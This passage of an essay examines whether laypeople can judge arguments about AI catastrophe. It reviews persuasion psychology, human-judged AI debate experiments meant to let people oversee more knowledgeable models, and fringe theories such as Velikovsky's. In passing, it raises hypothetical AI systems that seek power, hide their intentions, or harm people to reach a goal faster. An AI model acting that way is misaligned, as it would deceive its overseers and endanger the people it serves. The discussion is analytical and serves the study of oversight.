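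Caplan also argues that if his friend stopped sending links, the friend might have given up on him, but might also have run out of arguments. Because silence looks a little like defeat, continuing to argue is at least weak evidence for one's position. That gives both sides a reason to keep arguing forever, even when they have nothing new to say. Caplan's solution is to become known for speaking only when you have something to add. If a writer lacks that reputation, another book or essay from them about AI catastrophe is very little evidence for either side, since they would probably have written it anyway.

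## Whether lay audiences can tell sound arguments from unsound ones

To apply Bayes' rule to a convincing argument, a layperson needs to know how often arguments convince them when the claim is true and how often when it is false. Hardly anyone keeps track of this, but researchers have measured something close to it in other people by showing them good and bad arguments, or both sides of a question with a known answer.

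Discrimination is the ability to accept true claims more often than false ones, or sound arguments more often than unsound ones. It is easy to confuse with response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject claims whether or not they are true. Suppose three people each hear arguments for 100 true claims and 100 false ones. A trusting person believes 90 of each, and a stubborn person believes 10 of each. Both are right about 100 of the 200 claims, the same as they would get on average by tossing a coin. The third person believes 70 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones, and so is right about 140 and is the only one of the three for whom being convinced is evidence that a claim is true.

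### Two routes to persuasion

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s. According to the model, people respond to a persuasive message in one of two ways. When they are motivated and able to think about it, they examine its arguments and accept the claim if they agree with the arguments. Otherwise they rely on surface cues, such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are.

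In a classic test of this idea, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played recordings to 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. Every recording argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The psychologists varied three things:

- Half the students thought the exam might start the following year, when it would affect them, and half thought it might start in ten years.
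- Half heard strong arguments, such as that the exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The rest heard weak ones, such as that a friend of the author had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic job.
- Half thought the recording came from a report by a high school class, and half from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor.

The table shows how much more favourable strong arguments and an expert source made the students' attitudes, measured roughly in standard deviations.

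| | Strong instead of weak arguments | Expert instead of inexpert source |
|---|---|---|
| Exam might start next year | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Exam might start in ten years | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Students who might have to take the exam responded to the arguments, while the others responded mostly to the source. This seems to favor laypeople assessing AI risk arguments themselves, because someone who reads that AI may kill them has a strong reason to think hard about it.

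But the students who thought hardest barely cared whether a national commission or a class of teenagers had compiled the evidence. That is questionable, because if you can't check for yourself whether exams raised test scores elsewhere, it matters a lot who says they did. In the model, expertise is a surface cue, whereas Huemer would call it the better guide. Students even judged the speaker's qualifications more by the arguments than by the credentials. On an 11-point scale, strong arguments raised the rating from 4.9 to 7.6, while the Princeton professor's credentials raised it only from 5.7 to 6.8. So motivation made people rely more on their own judgement of the arguments, which improves their beliefs only if that judgement is good.

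Strong arguments are usually only modestly more persuasive than weak ones. In Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 13 comparisons with 1,684 people, the average correlation between argument strength and persuasion was 0.19. If half of an audience changed their minds overall, this would mean that strong arguments persuaded about 60% of those who heard them and weak ones about 40%. The results vary so much that a new study could plausibly find a slight advantage for weak arguments, or a correlation as high as 0.44.

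### Arguments that are strong because people like them

These figures don't measure whether people can tell sound arguments from unsound ones, because the psychologists chose the arguments by how people had reacted to them. Petty and colleagues took their strong arguments from a pool that had prompted mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier test, and their weak ones from a pool that had prompted mostly counterarguments. So they found that arguments people like are persuasive. The argument that cited improved test scores would have been just as strong by this definition even if someone had made up the scores.

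The persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared the result to finding that bachelors are unmarried. He pointed out that if the strong arguments had failed to persuade students who were thinking carefully, the researchers would have concluded that they had chosen the wrong arguments, not that the theory was wrong. The experiment therefore can't show that anyone recognised a sound argument, though its finding that involved students cared less about the source is still informative.

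One way round this problem is to assess the arguments by a standard that doesn't depend on whether people like them. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) did this for nine strong and nine weak arguments about the exam. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, used a checklist with questions such as whether a result might have another plausible explanation. About 3% of their answers counted against the strong arguments, compared with 25% for the weak ones. So the arguments people liked were better, which is some evidence in favour of lay judgement.

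However, the strong arguments were better in two respects, and one of them is much easier to notice. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguished how likely a proposal is to have some effect from how desirable that effect would be. One of the strong arguments said that the exam would lead to higher starting salaries, while one of the weak ones said that it would make students more anxious. People don't need to be good at reasoning to prefer the higher salary. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) found the same problem in other published studies, where some of the weak arguments described bad consequences and were therefore arguments against the proposal. When Areni and Lutz asked people to rate the exam arguments, the raters noticed only the difference in desirability. The Dutch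 analysis found that the weak arguments also gave poorer reasons to expect the effects they claimed.

The Dutch researchers then tested probability alone, on 60 students at the University of Nijmegen. All the students read that an oral exam would bring better grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries, but half read a version with weaker reasoning. In that version, a university where grades rose after it introduced the exam had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials, which could explain the improvement. The evidence about teaching came from a teacher instead of the education ministry, and the evidence about salaries came from a hotel and catering school.

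The weak version persuaded students just as well, even when the exam would affect them. With so few participants, the experiment would miss an effect of the average size in Carpenter's meta-analysis about two times in three, so this null result is not strong evidence. It is more telling that when the researchers asked students to list their thoughts about the text, only 2 of the 302 thoughts mentioned any of the flaws. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied both desirability and probability in a follow-up experiment, reported in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, and again found that only desirability affected persuasion.

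This is a bad sign for laypeople who want to assess AI catastrophe arguments, because the students failed to notice when the reasons given for claims about probability were weak. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, so the dispute is mostly about whether it is likely. All of Carlsmith's premises except premise 6 are claims about probability.

Adding arguments in favour of a proposal can reduce support for it. Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, asked people about a new railway route that would cut half an hour from a journey. When they added that the route would also be less curvy, quieter and smoother, average support fell from 3.75 to 3.47 on a five-point scale, even though none of these features makes the route worse. In a similar experiment about renovating a cultural centre, extra arguments raised support from 3.88 to 4.22, perhaps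 because readers thought they were nearly as good as the main one. These experiments also defined strength by desirability, so they did not test the effect of soundness. But they suggest that an author can make a case more convincing by cutting true but minor points, even though cutting them has little bearing on whether the conclusion is true.

### Debates with a known answer

A better test needs questions with right answers, judges who don't know those answers, and advocates for both sides. AI researchers have run several such experiments to find out whether people could supervise more knowledgeable AI systems by having two of them argue and picking a winner.

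The early results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) that reading one argument for each of two answers did not make people more accurate. Real debates let each side reply, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) they paid professional writers to add counterarguments, which did not help either. One question asked about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human captives. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but the argument for that answer quoted the ship's own words about its masters and added that bounty hunters typically want their captives in good condition.

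Sixteen judges, the better half of an initial group of 32, answered such questions with limited time to look at the story and the option to abstain. Without arguments they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With both rounds of arguments they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The arguments didn't help, though the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments, those for the right answers scored higher, so the result can't be explained by the two sides arguing equally well.

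*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result with questions from the same collection. The debaters were AI models that could read the story, while the judges could not. Judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and two possible answers, and 88% of the time after a three-round debate. People in earlier research who had the full text were right 89% of the time, though Khan and colleagues expected such readers to score higher on the questions selected for their study. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion, notes that letting the judges question the debaters made little difference.

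The judges in the second experiment had more to gain from the arguments, because they had no other information. They also had unusual help from a program that checked the debaters' quotations against the story and marked the genuine ones. The researchers told judges to trust only those, so a judge could be sure that a character had said something and had to decide only what it meant. The judges were also not typical laypeople, because the researchers trained 30 people and kept the 21 whose answers agreed best with the others' and whose explanations were best.

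Later experiments used real disputes instead of stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged claims about it correctly 70.1% of the time with the help of a debate. Many of them must already have known something about the subject, so the arguments explain only part of this accuracy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) staged debates about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Another was supersonic passenger aircraft, where a judge might have to decide whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of the AI model Claude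 Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. No program verified their quotations, and neither copy had special access to the answer. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

Judges chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. The improvement is statistically significant, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 judges being right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had guessed, about 46 would have been right on average, and there is about a 9% chance that 53 or more would have been. So the debate clearly moved judges away from false beliefs, but it is less clear that it left them better off than guessing. AI models that answered the same questions without reading any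 debate were right about 85% of the time, so judges would have been right more often if they had adopted a model's answer.

The table brings together the results that have a figure for comparison, including some in which the judges heard only one adviser.

| Experiment | What judges read | Right without it | Right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Two-round debate | 74.8% | 72.2% |
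| Khan and colleagues | Debate | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | One adviser | 60% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

If judges recognise true and false claims equally well, these accuracies can be converted into likelihood ratios. Someone who is right 88% of the time after a debate accepts 88% of true claims and 12% of false ones, a ratio of about 7. If they give a claim a 5% chance and the debate then persuades them of it, they should raise that to 28%. For someone who is right 57.6% of the time, the ratio is 1.4 and the probability rises only to 6.7%. The evidence so far therefore allows anything from a large change of mind to almost none, depending on which experiment most resembles the dispute about AI.

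### Hearing only one side

A layperson who reads one book is in the position of the judges with a single adviser. In both experiments, the researchers had the adviser argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always or never believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time. Khan and colleagues' judges did much better than that, even though nobody argued the other side, so they must have noticed something about the arguments for wrong answers. They could ask the adviser questions, and they had the verified quotations. The judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues could also ask questions but had no verified quotations, and talking to the adviser did not help them.

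Advice from a single adviser also becomes less informative as it becomes more persuasive. Khan and colleagues had AI models write several versions of each argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. With a single adviser, this helped wrong advisers more than right ones and made judges less accurate. In debates, it made judges more accurate, because debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. The judges in this part of the research were AI models, so people might respond differently. But the result for single advisers is what one would expect when a judge hears only the best of twenty attempts.

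Debates didn't suffer in the same way, possibly because readers can compare the two arguments side by side, even when both are equally convincing on their own. For instance, they can check whether one debater ignored the other's best point.

Comparing two sides of an argument is harder if you read one and then the other. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because earlier research had found that taking turns can bias a judge towards whoever speaks second. Alexander had a similar experience when he read Velikovsky and his critics, finding whichever side he had read last convincing. A layperson who wants to compare a book about AI with its critics should probably take one disputed premise at a time and read the two passages side by side.

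Other kinds of help have been less successful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged the answers of an AI system that was usually but not always right. In one, participants had to consider the system's arguments for both possible answers. In the other, they could research its answers online, and some also received guidance from the system on how to check its claims. The researchers concluded that it is hard to give people meaningful help with this task. A reader of an expert's book faces a similar task, because the expert is probably right about most things and the reader has to find the exceptions.

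### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are harder to fool than people usually suppose, and some of these results support him. In the exam experiment, only two of the eight groups were significantly keener on the exam than students who had heard no recording, and both had heard strong arguments for a change that might affect them. Three of the four groups that heard weak arguments were slightly less keen than those who had heard no recording, though these differences could be due to chance. The judges who were right 78% of the time with one adviser were not easy to fool either.

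People can be hard to fool because they are good at telling true claims from false ones, or because they reject nearly everything. Someone who believes only 10 of every 100 claims, whether true or false, is rarely fooled but also rejects 90 of every 100 true claims. This policy looks excellent on unusual claims when few of them are true. If 10 of every 1,000 dramatic warnings are true, someone who dismisses them all is right 99% of the time without being able to identify the 10 that matter.

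So even if Mercier is right that most attempts to mislead people fail, a layperson's reaction to an AI catastrophe argument could still be nearly worthless as evidence. To defend direct assessment, he would need to show that people accept surprising claims more often when those claims are true. The debates about mirror life and supersonic aircraft come closest to testing this, and they support him only modestly. The Nijmegen students are also a problem for him because, although they weren't especially gullible, they were no more sceptical of the bad reasoning than of the good.

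The researchers had used pilot tests to check whether people saw the flaws, and had adjusted the texts where necessary. Perhaps people can find such flaws when someone asks them to look, but don't look while reading about an exam. If so, the problem is partly habit, and a layperson who deliberately asks what else could explain each claim may do better than the students did. But even people who know how to judge an argument have to apply the same standards to conclusions they like.

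### Where lay judgement works

The best result came when debaters had read the story and judges could trust the quotations. Reviewing earlier research, Carro and colleagues report that debate doesn't consistently beat answering directly when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. They also cite a finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the advocates must know more than the audience and must convey some of that knowledge in a form the audience can check.

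Parts of the dispute about AI are like this. Researchers who test AI systems know things that laypeople don't, and can publish records of what a system did. A layperson can check that a record exists and has been quoted accurately, which is roughly what the quotation program did for the judges. This could help with the technical part of Carlsmith's premise 3. But premises 4 and 5 are mostly forecasts, so neither side has an equivalent of the story to consult. Skilled advocates may then be no better than their audience at telling which answer is right, and the outcome of a debate between them may depend mainly on debating skill.

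Laypeople also make fewer mistakes when they are willing to leave a question open. In the two-round debates, Parrish and colleagues first set the payments so that judges gained by answering when they were at least 60% sure, then raised that threshold to 75%. When judges had read the arguments, the change reduced wrong answers from 20.7% to 13.3% of judgements, but also reduced right answers from 72.2% to 64.7%. Under the stricter rule, people who had read the arguments were no more likely to be wrong than people who hadn't. This supports a mild version of suspending judgement, in which a layperson considers the arguments but adopts a belief only when one side seems clearly better.

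That policy depends on confidence being a useful signal, which it seems to be after a debate. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were very confident after a debate were more likely to be right, and that those who started out less confident benefited more from it. Khan and colleagues found that judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debates than after hearing a single adviser. So a reader's certainty after finishing one book deserves less trust than their certainty after comparing the book with a good reply. In both cases, the certainty may have causes unrelated to soundness, such as how easy the explanation was to follow.

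Several judges can also do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, the best human result in their experiments. Friends who read both sides of the AI dispute could try something similar, as long as they write down their answers before discussing them.

Correcting someone's mistake on one question may not help them judge related ones. Carro and colleagues asked some judges about a related question instead of the one they had just seen debated. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the increase was not statistically significant. A person who learns that they were wrong about one premise of an AI catastrophe argument may have to examine the next one from scratch.

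## Why an unsound argument can feel convincing

A reader can feel certain after finishing a book for reasons that have little to do with whether its argument is sound. Psychologists have found several factors that make claims more convincing without making them more likely to be true. If a factor does this equally for true and false claims, the reader accepts more of both, and being convinced becomes weaker evidence that a claim is true. The same factors can also make arguments that dismiss the danger of AI more convincing, so their existence doesn't mean that people overrate that danger.

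### Repetition and ease of reading

People tend to judge a statement truer if they have come across it before. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* describes the first experiment on this, in which Hasher and colleagues had people rate the truth of trivia statements over several sessions. Repeated statements got higher ratings than new ones, whether or not they were true.

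*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repeating a statement makes it seem truer by 0.37 standard deviations, so a typical repeated statement seems truer than about 64% of new ones. An older meta-analysis of 51 studies found an effect between 0.39 and 0.50, depending on the method. The newer figure corrects for some small studies with weak results that have probably gone unpublished.

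Repetition made true and false statements seem truer by similar amounts. Suppose a reader would believe 50 of 100 true claims and 30 of 100 false ones on first hearing them. If repetition makes every claim seem truer by 0.37 standard deviations, and perceived truth follows a bell curve, the reader will believe about 64 of the true claims and 44 of the false ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.47, so the reader's belief in a claim is weaker evidence that it is true.

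Being clever offers little protection against the illusory truth effect. Earlier studies that Ye and colleagues review found it in people of differing cognitive ability, in people who already had the relevant knowledge, and in people who were paid for accurate answers. Rewording a statement did not reliably weaken the effect. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with each increase in repetitions. The effect was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17, and repetition did not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

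*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states its thesis in its six-word title, so anyone who reads three reviews of the book will see that thesis at least three times. Cegłowski's description of AI risk as "string theory for computer programmers" is just as easy to remember, and Boing Boing was still repeating it ten years later. Reading either line again teaches someone nothing new about AI, unless the person repeating it has checked it independently.

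The usual explanation for the effect is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. Familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Another theory is that repetition strengthens the links between related ideas in memory, and both could be right. If fluency is the cause, clear writing should also make claims seem truer than they should. But Ye and colleagues measured only repetition, so their figure doesn't show how much clear writing adds.

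Fluency can also be a useful sign of understanding. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) argues that people find it hard to speak fluently about a complicated subject, so those who manage it usually have organised knowledge. Language models break this connection because they write false statements as smoothly as true ones. Suppose 80% of people who understand a subject write about it fluently, and 40% of those who don't. If the two groups write equally often, a fluent essay is twice as likely to come from someone who understands the subject. If everyone starts using language models and 95% of each group produces fluent essays, fluency no longer distinguishes them.

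Maynard presents this as a hypothesis, and acknowledges that people may learn to discount fluent prose, as they learned to distrust advertising. Fluent prose was not a very good sign of a sound argument even before language models, since Velikovsky wrote well enough to convince Alexander.

### Believing statements that you know are false

Truth bias is a tendency to believe information whether or not it is true. *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on it. Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports in which true statements appeared in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other less serious. Half the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. The false statements had more influence on the prison terms that these distracted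 participants recommended than on those the others recommended.

Gilbert and colleagues concluded that understanding a statement involves believing it at first, and that rejecting it takes a second step, which distraction can prevent. *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* describes an earlier experiment that also suggested this. Interrupting people cut their success at identifying false statements from 55% to 35%, but did not make them worse at identifying true ones.

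Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, found that attentive people are vulnerable too, so a layperson can't avoid the problem just by reading somewhere quiet. In their first experiment, 74 students in Brussels heard the crime reports from two speakers and knew which one read only false statements. They still judged a criminal more harshly when the false statements made his crime sound worse, by 0.48 standard deviations if they were doing a distracting task and by 0.57 if they weren't.

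A second experiment, with 43 students, followed the original more closely. The false statements shifted judgements by 1.35 standard deviations among distracted students and 1.00 among the others, and the difference between the groups was not significant. However, the distracted students responded correctly on only 18% of the digit trials, so they may have mostly ignored the digits. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether distraction matters, but the false statements clearly influenced the undistracted students.

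Other researchers doubt that people begin by believing everything. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out that most of the evidence for this theory comes from studies that used invented facts, such as statements about an imaginary animal called a glark, which nobody can check against what they already know. Millar, who bases his advice to laypeople partly on truth bias, cites their research as evidence that people automatically reject claims that contradict their existing beliefs. If so, a layperson is better protected against false claims about how companies behave than against false claims about how developers train AI systems.

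Pantazi and colleagues also found a weaker truth bias when they presented the statements as a list instead of a story. This is a reason to be cautious about vivid stories, which both sides of the AI dispute use. A warning about AI might describe a system that gives everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, a case Thorstad put to GPT-4o. Cegłowski describes visitors in robes who expect a UFO. A reader who knows that both cases are imaginary might still come to see AI systems as more reckless, or people who worry about them as more cult-like, than the evidence warrants. However, the experiments didn't test thought experiments, and an openly imaginary case may have less influence than a false statement about a particular crime.

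### Detail that explains nothing

In 2008 the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and four colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions added a sentence that explained nothing, saying that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. Such additions made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not to 48 experts.

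Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the study online with 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike the original study, they did not find that it raised ratings of bad explanations significantly more than ratings of good ones. They also collected ratings from 887 students over many years of teaching, using the example about knowing facts. On a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation averaged 0.28 with the brain scans and 0.83 without them, while the bad one averaged about zero either way.

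The effect of irrelevant detail varies with the audience and the example. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, cited by Väth and colleagues, found a mild effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when researchers asked how satisfying an explanation was than when they asked how convincing it was. Irrelevant detail may therefore increase people's sense of understanding more than it changes their beliefs.

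Later research suggests that irrelevant detail from sciences other than neuroscience also makes explanations more appealing. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested explanations from six sciences, adding irrelevant detail from a more basic science to some of them. One question was why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. The bad explanation was only that head-bobbing is common in the mating season, and the expanded version added that aggression is linked to high testosterone. Across all six sciences, such detail raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26 on a scale from −3 to 3.

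That is some evidence that people like reductive explanations, which refer to smaller parts or more basic processes. But the effect was statistically significant only in psychology. It fell just short of significance in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, and in social science, adding psychology made explanations less popular. Quality also mattered much more than irrelevant detail, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53.

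People seem to judge explanations well when they can compare them directly. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) had 255 people compare good and bad explanations, and they generally picked the good ones. In another study, 322 people found longer explanations more satisfying, and irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more appealing independently of length. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people also like explanations that list more causes, and explanations that give a phenomenon a label that explains nothing.

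People can easily make the same mistake about AI in either direction. One person might say that an AI system will seek power because its training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and another might say that it can't because it only multiplies matrices. Both reasons sound technical and describe something real, but they apply to harmless systems as well as dangerous ones. To support or undermine Carlsmith's third premise, a writer would have to explain why training does or doesn't tend to produce power-seeking.

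### Feeling well informed

People also overestimate how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, explain step by step how the devices worked, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, apparently because trying to explain something revealed gaps that people hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Väth and colleagues cite later research suggesting that experts can have a similar illusion about their own fields.

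A reader who finds the AI catastrophe argument convincing could try to write down every step between a company rewarding a model for good answers and that model seeking power. A reader who thinks people could simply switch off a dangerous AI could write down who would do it and how they would know they needed to. Both would probably find gaps in their explanations. These gaps would show that the readers understand less than they thought, but not whether an AI catastrophe is likely.

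Even someone who understands everything they have read may not have seen the arguments for the other side. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people in the United States to advise a school whose water supply was drying up on whether to merge with another school or stay separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side.

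In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the arguments for merging and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against. Yet people who had read only one side felt as well informed and as competent to decide as the control group. They were also more confident in their recommendations, averaging 71 on a 100-point scale, while the control group averaged 65.

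It may be unfair to call this an illusion, because the participants had no way of knowing anything was missing. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that people outside experiments often don't know what they are missing either. They ran the experiment twice and got similar results, but both times the school was fictional and participants had little reason to care about it.

A layperson reading about AI usually knows which side the author is on, but may still underestimate what the author left out. A book about why AI will kill everyone, or Cegłowski's eleven arguments against Bostrom, can feel like a complete account of the subject. If the school experiment is representative, readers will be most confident when they have seen only one side.

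About a third of the people who later read the other side's arguments changed their recommendation, although Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first opinions would stick. The group's support for merging ended up close to the control group's, and its average confidence fell from 71 to 67. People who already have strong opinions about AI may be less likely to change their minds, since Gehlbach and colleagues contrast their result with an older study in which people held on to their views about capital punishment.

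### When clarity ends the search

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that a false feeling of understanding does more harm than an ordinary mistake. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need a way to decide when to stop. Nguyen thinks they often use a feeling of clarity. When the pieces of a subject fit together and new cases are easy to explain, it seems reasonable to move on. This usually works, because real understanding tends to produce the same feeling.

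A system of ideas can make people feel that they understand something when they don't. One of Nguyen's examples is a conspiracy theory that offers a quick explanation for every event. Someone who believes it feels that the world finally makes sense, so they stop looking for mistakes, including mistakes in the theory. Nguyen makes a similar point about simple numbers, which can make a complicated question seem settled because they are easy to compare and repeat.

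Carlsmith's 5% estimate could feel convincing to someone who remembers the number but forgets how much it changed when he tried lower and higher probabilities for his premises. So could the idea that a dangerous AI would hide its intentions, because a reader can then treat bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as deception. On the other side, Cegłowski's comparison with religion seems to explain the money, the urgency and the talk of immortality all at once. A reader who finds this satisfying may never ask whether Carlsmith's premises are true.

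A correct theory also explains many things at once, so a reader who distrusted every clear explanation would reject good ones too. Nguyen argues only that clarity is a poor reason to stop looking when someone could have produced it without getting closer to the truth.

The school experiment gives some reason to doubt that people stop so easily. Participants felt well informed, but when Gehlbach and colleagues asked how curious they were to read a second article, the average answer was 70 out of 100. Those who felt better informed were, if anything, slightly more curious. But expressing curiosity in a survey is easier than finishing a book by someone you expect to disagree with.

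## Fringe theories that persuaded educated outsiders

The experiments on persuasion mostly lasted a few minutes and used topics that participants had little reason to care about. Outside the laboratory, some highly educated people have believed for years in theories that nearly every specialist considers wrong.

### Velikovsky's comet

In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that a huge comet burst out of Jupiter around 1500 BC, passed close to Earth several times and became the planet Venus. He said it also briefly stopped Earth's rotation, parted the Red Sea and dropped edible carbohydrates on the Israelites. His evidence was that peoples all over the world told similar stories about floods, fire from the sky and days of the wrong length. The book was a bestseller for months. The historian Steven Shapin, writing in the London Review of Books, says that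 Velikovsky lectured to large and enraptured campus audiences in the late 1960s, and that his followers included some scientists with appropriate credentials. *Ages in Chaos*, the sequel that convinced Alexander, shifted the dates of much of ancient history by about five centuries.

Part of Velikovsky's appeal was that he combined fields that hardly anyone knows together. In Linda Hall Library's *Immanuel Velikovsy* (2022), the historian of science William Ashworth recalls reading *Worlds in Collision* as a physics student. The comparative mythology, about which he knew nothing, awed him, but the celestial mechanics made him laugh. He noticed that Velikovsky treated hydrocarbons, found in petroleum, as carbohydrates, found in bread. The astronomer Carl Sagan recalled a professor of Semitic languages who thought the ancient history was nonsense but was impressed by the astronomy. These are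 only two people's recollections, but it makes sense that readers would catch the mistakes in their own field and give the author the benefit of the doubt elsewhere.

Refuting all of Velikovsky's theory took several specialists. The American Association for the Advancement of Science held a session in 1974 to dispute his ideas, according to *Some Should Not Be Heard* (Wasserman, 1977). The programme, reproduced by the Velikovsky Archive, lists Peter Huber on ancient records, Derral Mulholland on the motions of the planets and Sagan on Venus. Huber used cuneiform texts to show that people in Mesopotamia were watching Venus long before the date Velikovsky gave for its origin. Few laypeople can read cuneiform or work out whether a comet could leave Jupiter and end up in a nearly circular orbit.

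A layperson could try to judge Velikovsky by his predictions instead, but these made him look good. According to *More Velikovsky Paraphernalia* (2012), a group of his supporters published a pamphlet claiming that observation had confirmed at least eight of them. He had correctly said that Venus was hot and that Jupiter gave off radio noise. Sagan replied that Velikovsky never said how hot Venus was, and that another astronomer had proposed a hot Venus ten years earlier for a better reason. Velikovsky had also said that Venus was rich in hydrocarbon gases, but its atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide. A list of successes is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill unless the reader also knows the failures and roughly how surprising each success was.

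Some scientists threatened to boycott the textbooks of Velikovsky's publisher, Macmillan, which gave up the book and dismissed its editor. This looked like suppression to outsiders, and Velikovsky compared himself to Galileo. The velikovsky.info page *Stephen Jay Gould* quotes the palaeontologist's reply that persecution does not make a man a Galileo, because "he must also be right". That is true, but it doesn't help an outsider judge whether Velikovsky was right.

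Velikovsky's explanation of his critics was a better warning sign. He said that scientists attacked him because humanity had repressed its traumatic memory of the ancient catastrophes. On this theory, opposition from experts counts as support, so nothing they say can count against it. Shapin suggests another sign, which he calls "hyperscience". People with implausible theories often make a great show of being scientific, with masses of references and lectures on open-mindedness. He admits that this rule has exceptions, and a layperson would find it hard to apply, since someone with a correct but unpopular theory also has good reason to cite a lot of evidence and ask for a fair hearing.

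### Fomenko, Kasparov and the missing centuries

Anatoly Fomenko, a respected mathematician at Moscow State University, argues that most of what we call ancient history happened in the Middle Ages. He claims that historians have copied the same events into several different periods, and that institutions including the Vatican and the Romanov dynasty falsified the records. In one of his main arguments, he compares the lengths of successive reigns in two dynasties that historians place centuries apart, and claims the matches are too close to be chance.

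The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov found much of this persuasive, although he did not accept Fomenko's alternative history. In an essay called "Mathematics of the Past", he raised his own doubts about the usual dates, asking how the Romans could have done the calculations for their great buildings with Roman numerals, which are poorly suited to arithmetic. The argument contains no obvious mistake, but the Romans calculated with counters on a board and used the numerals to write down the results. Fantl had this kind of flaw in mind when he said that amateurs often miss what lies outside an argument.

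The reign lengths have a similar problem. Suppose there's a 30% chance that two unrelated reigns have roughly the same length. The chance that ten in a row match is then about 1 in 170,000, which would impress anyone who knows some probability. But historians object that Fomenko merges some rulers, splits others and chooses between alternative dates. If that gives him three independent attempts at each match, the chance of each match rises to about 66%, and the chance of ten in a row to about 1 in 67. Someone who compared a hundred pairs of dynasties should then expect to find one or two runs of ten. A mathematician who doesn't know the king lists can check the multiplication but can't see how many such choices Fomenko made.

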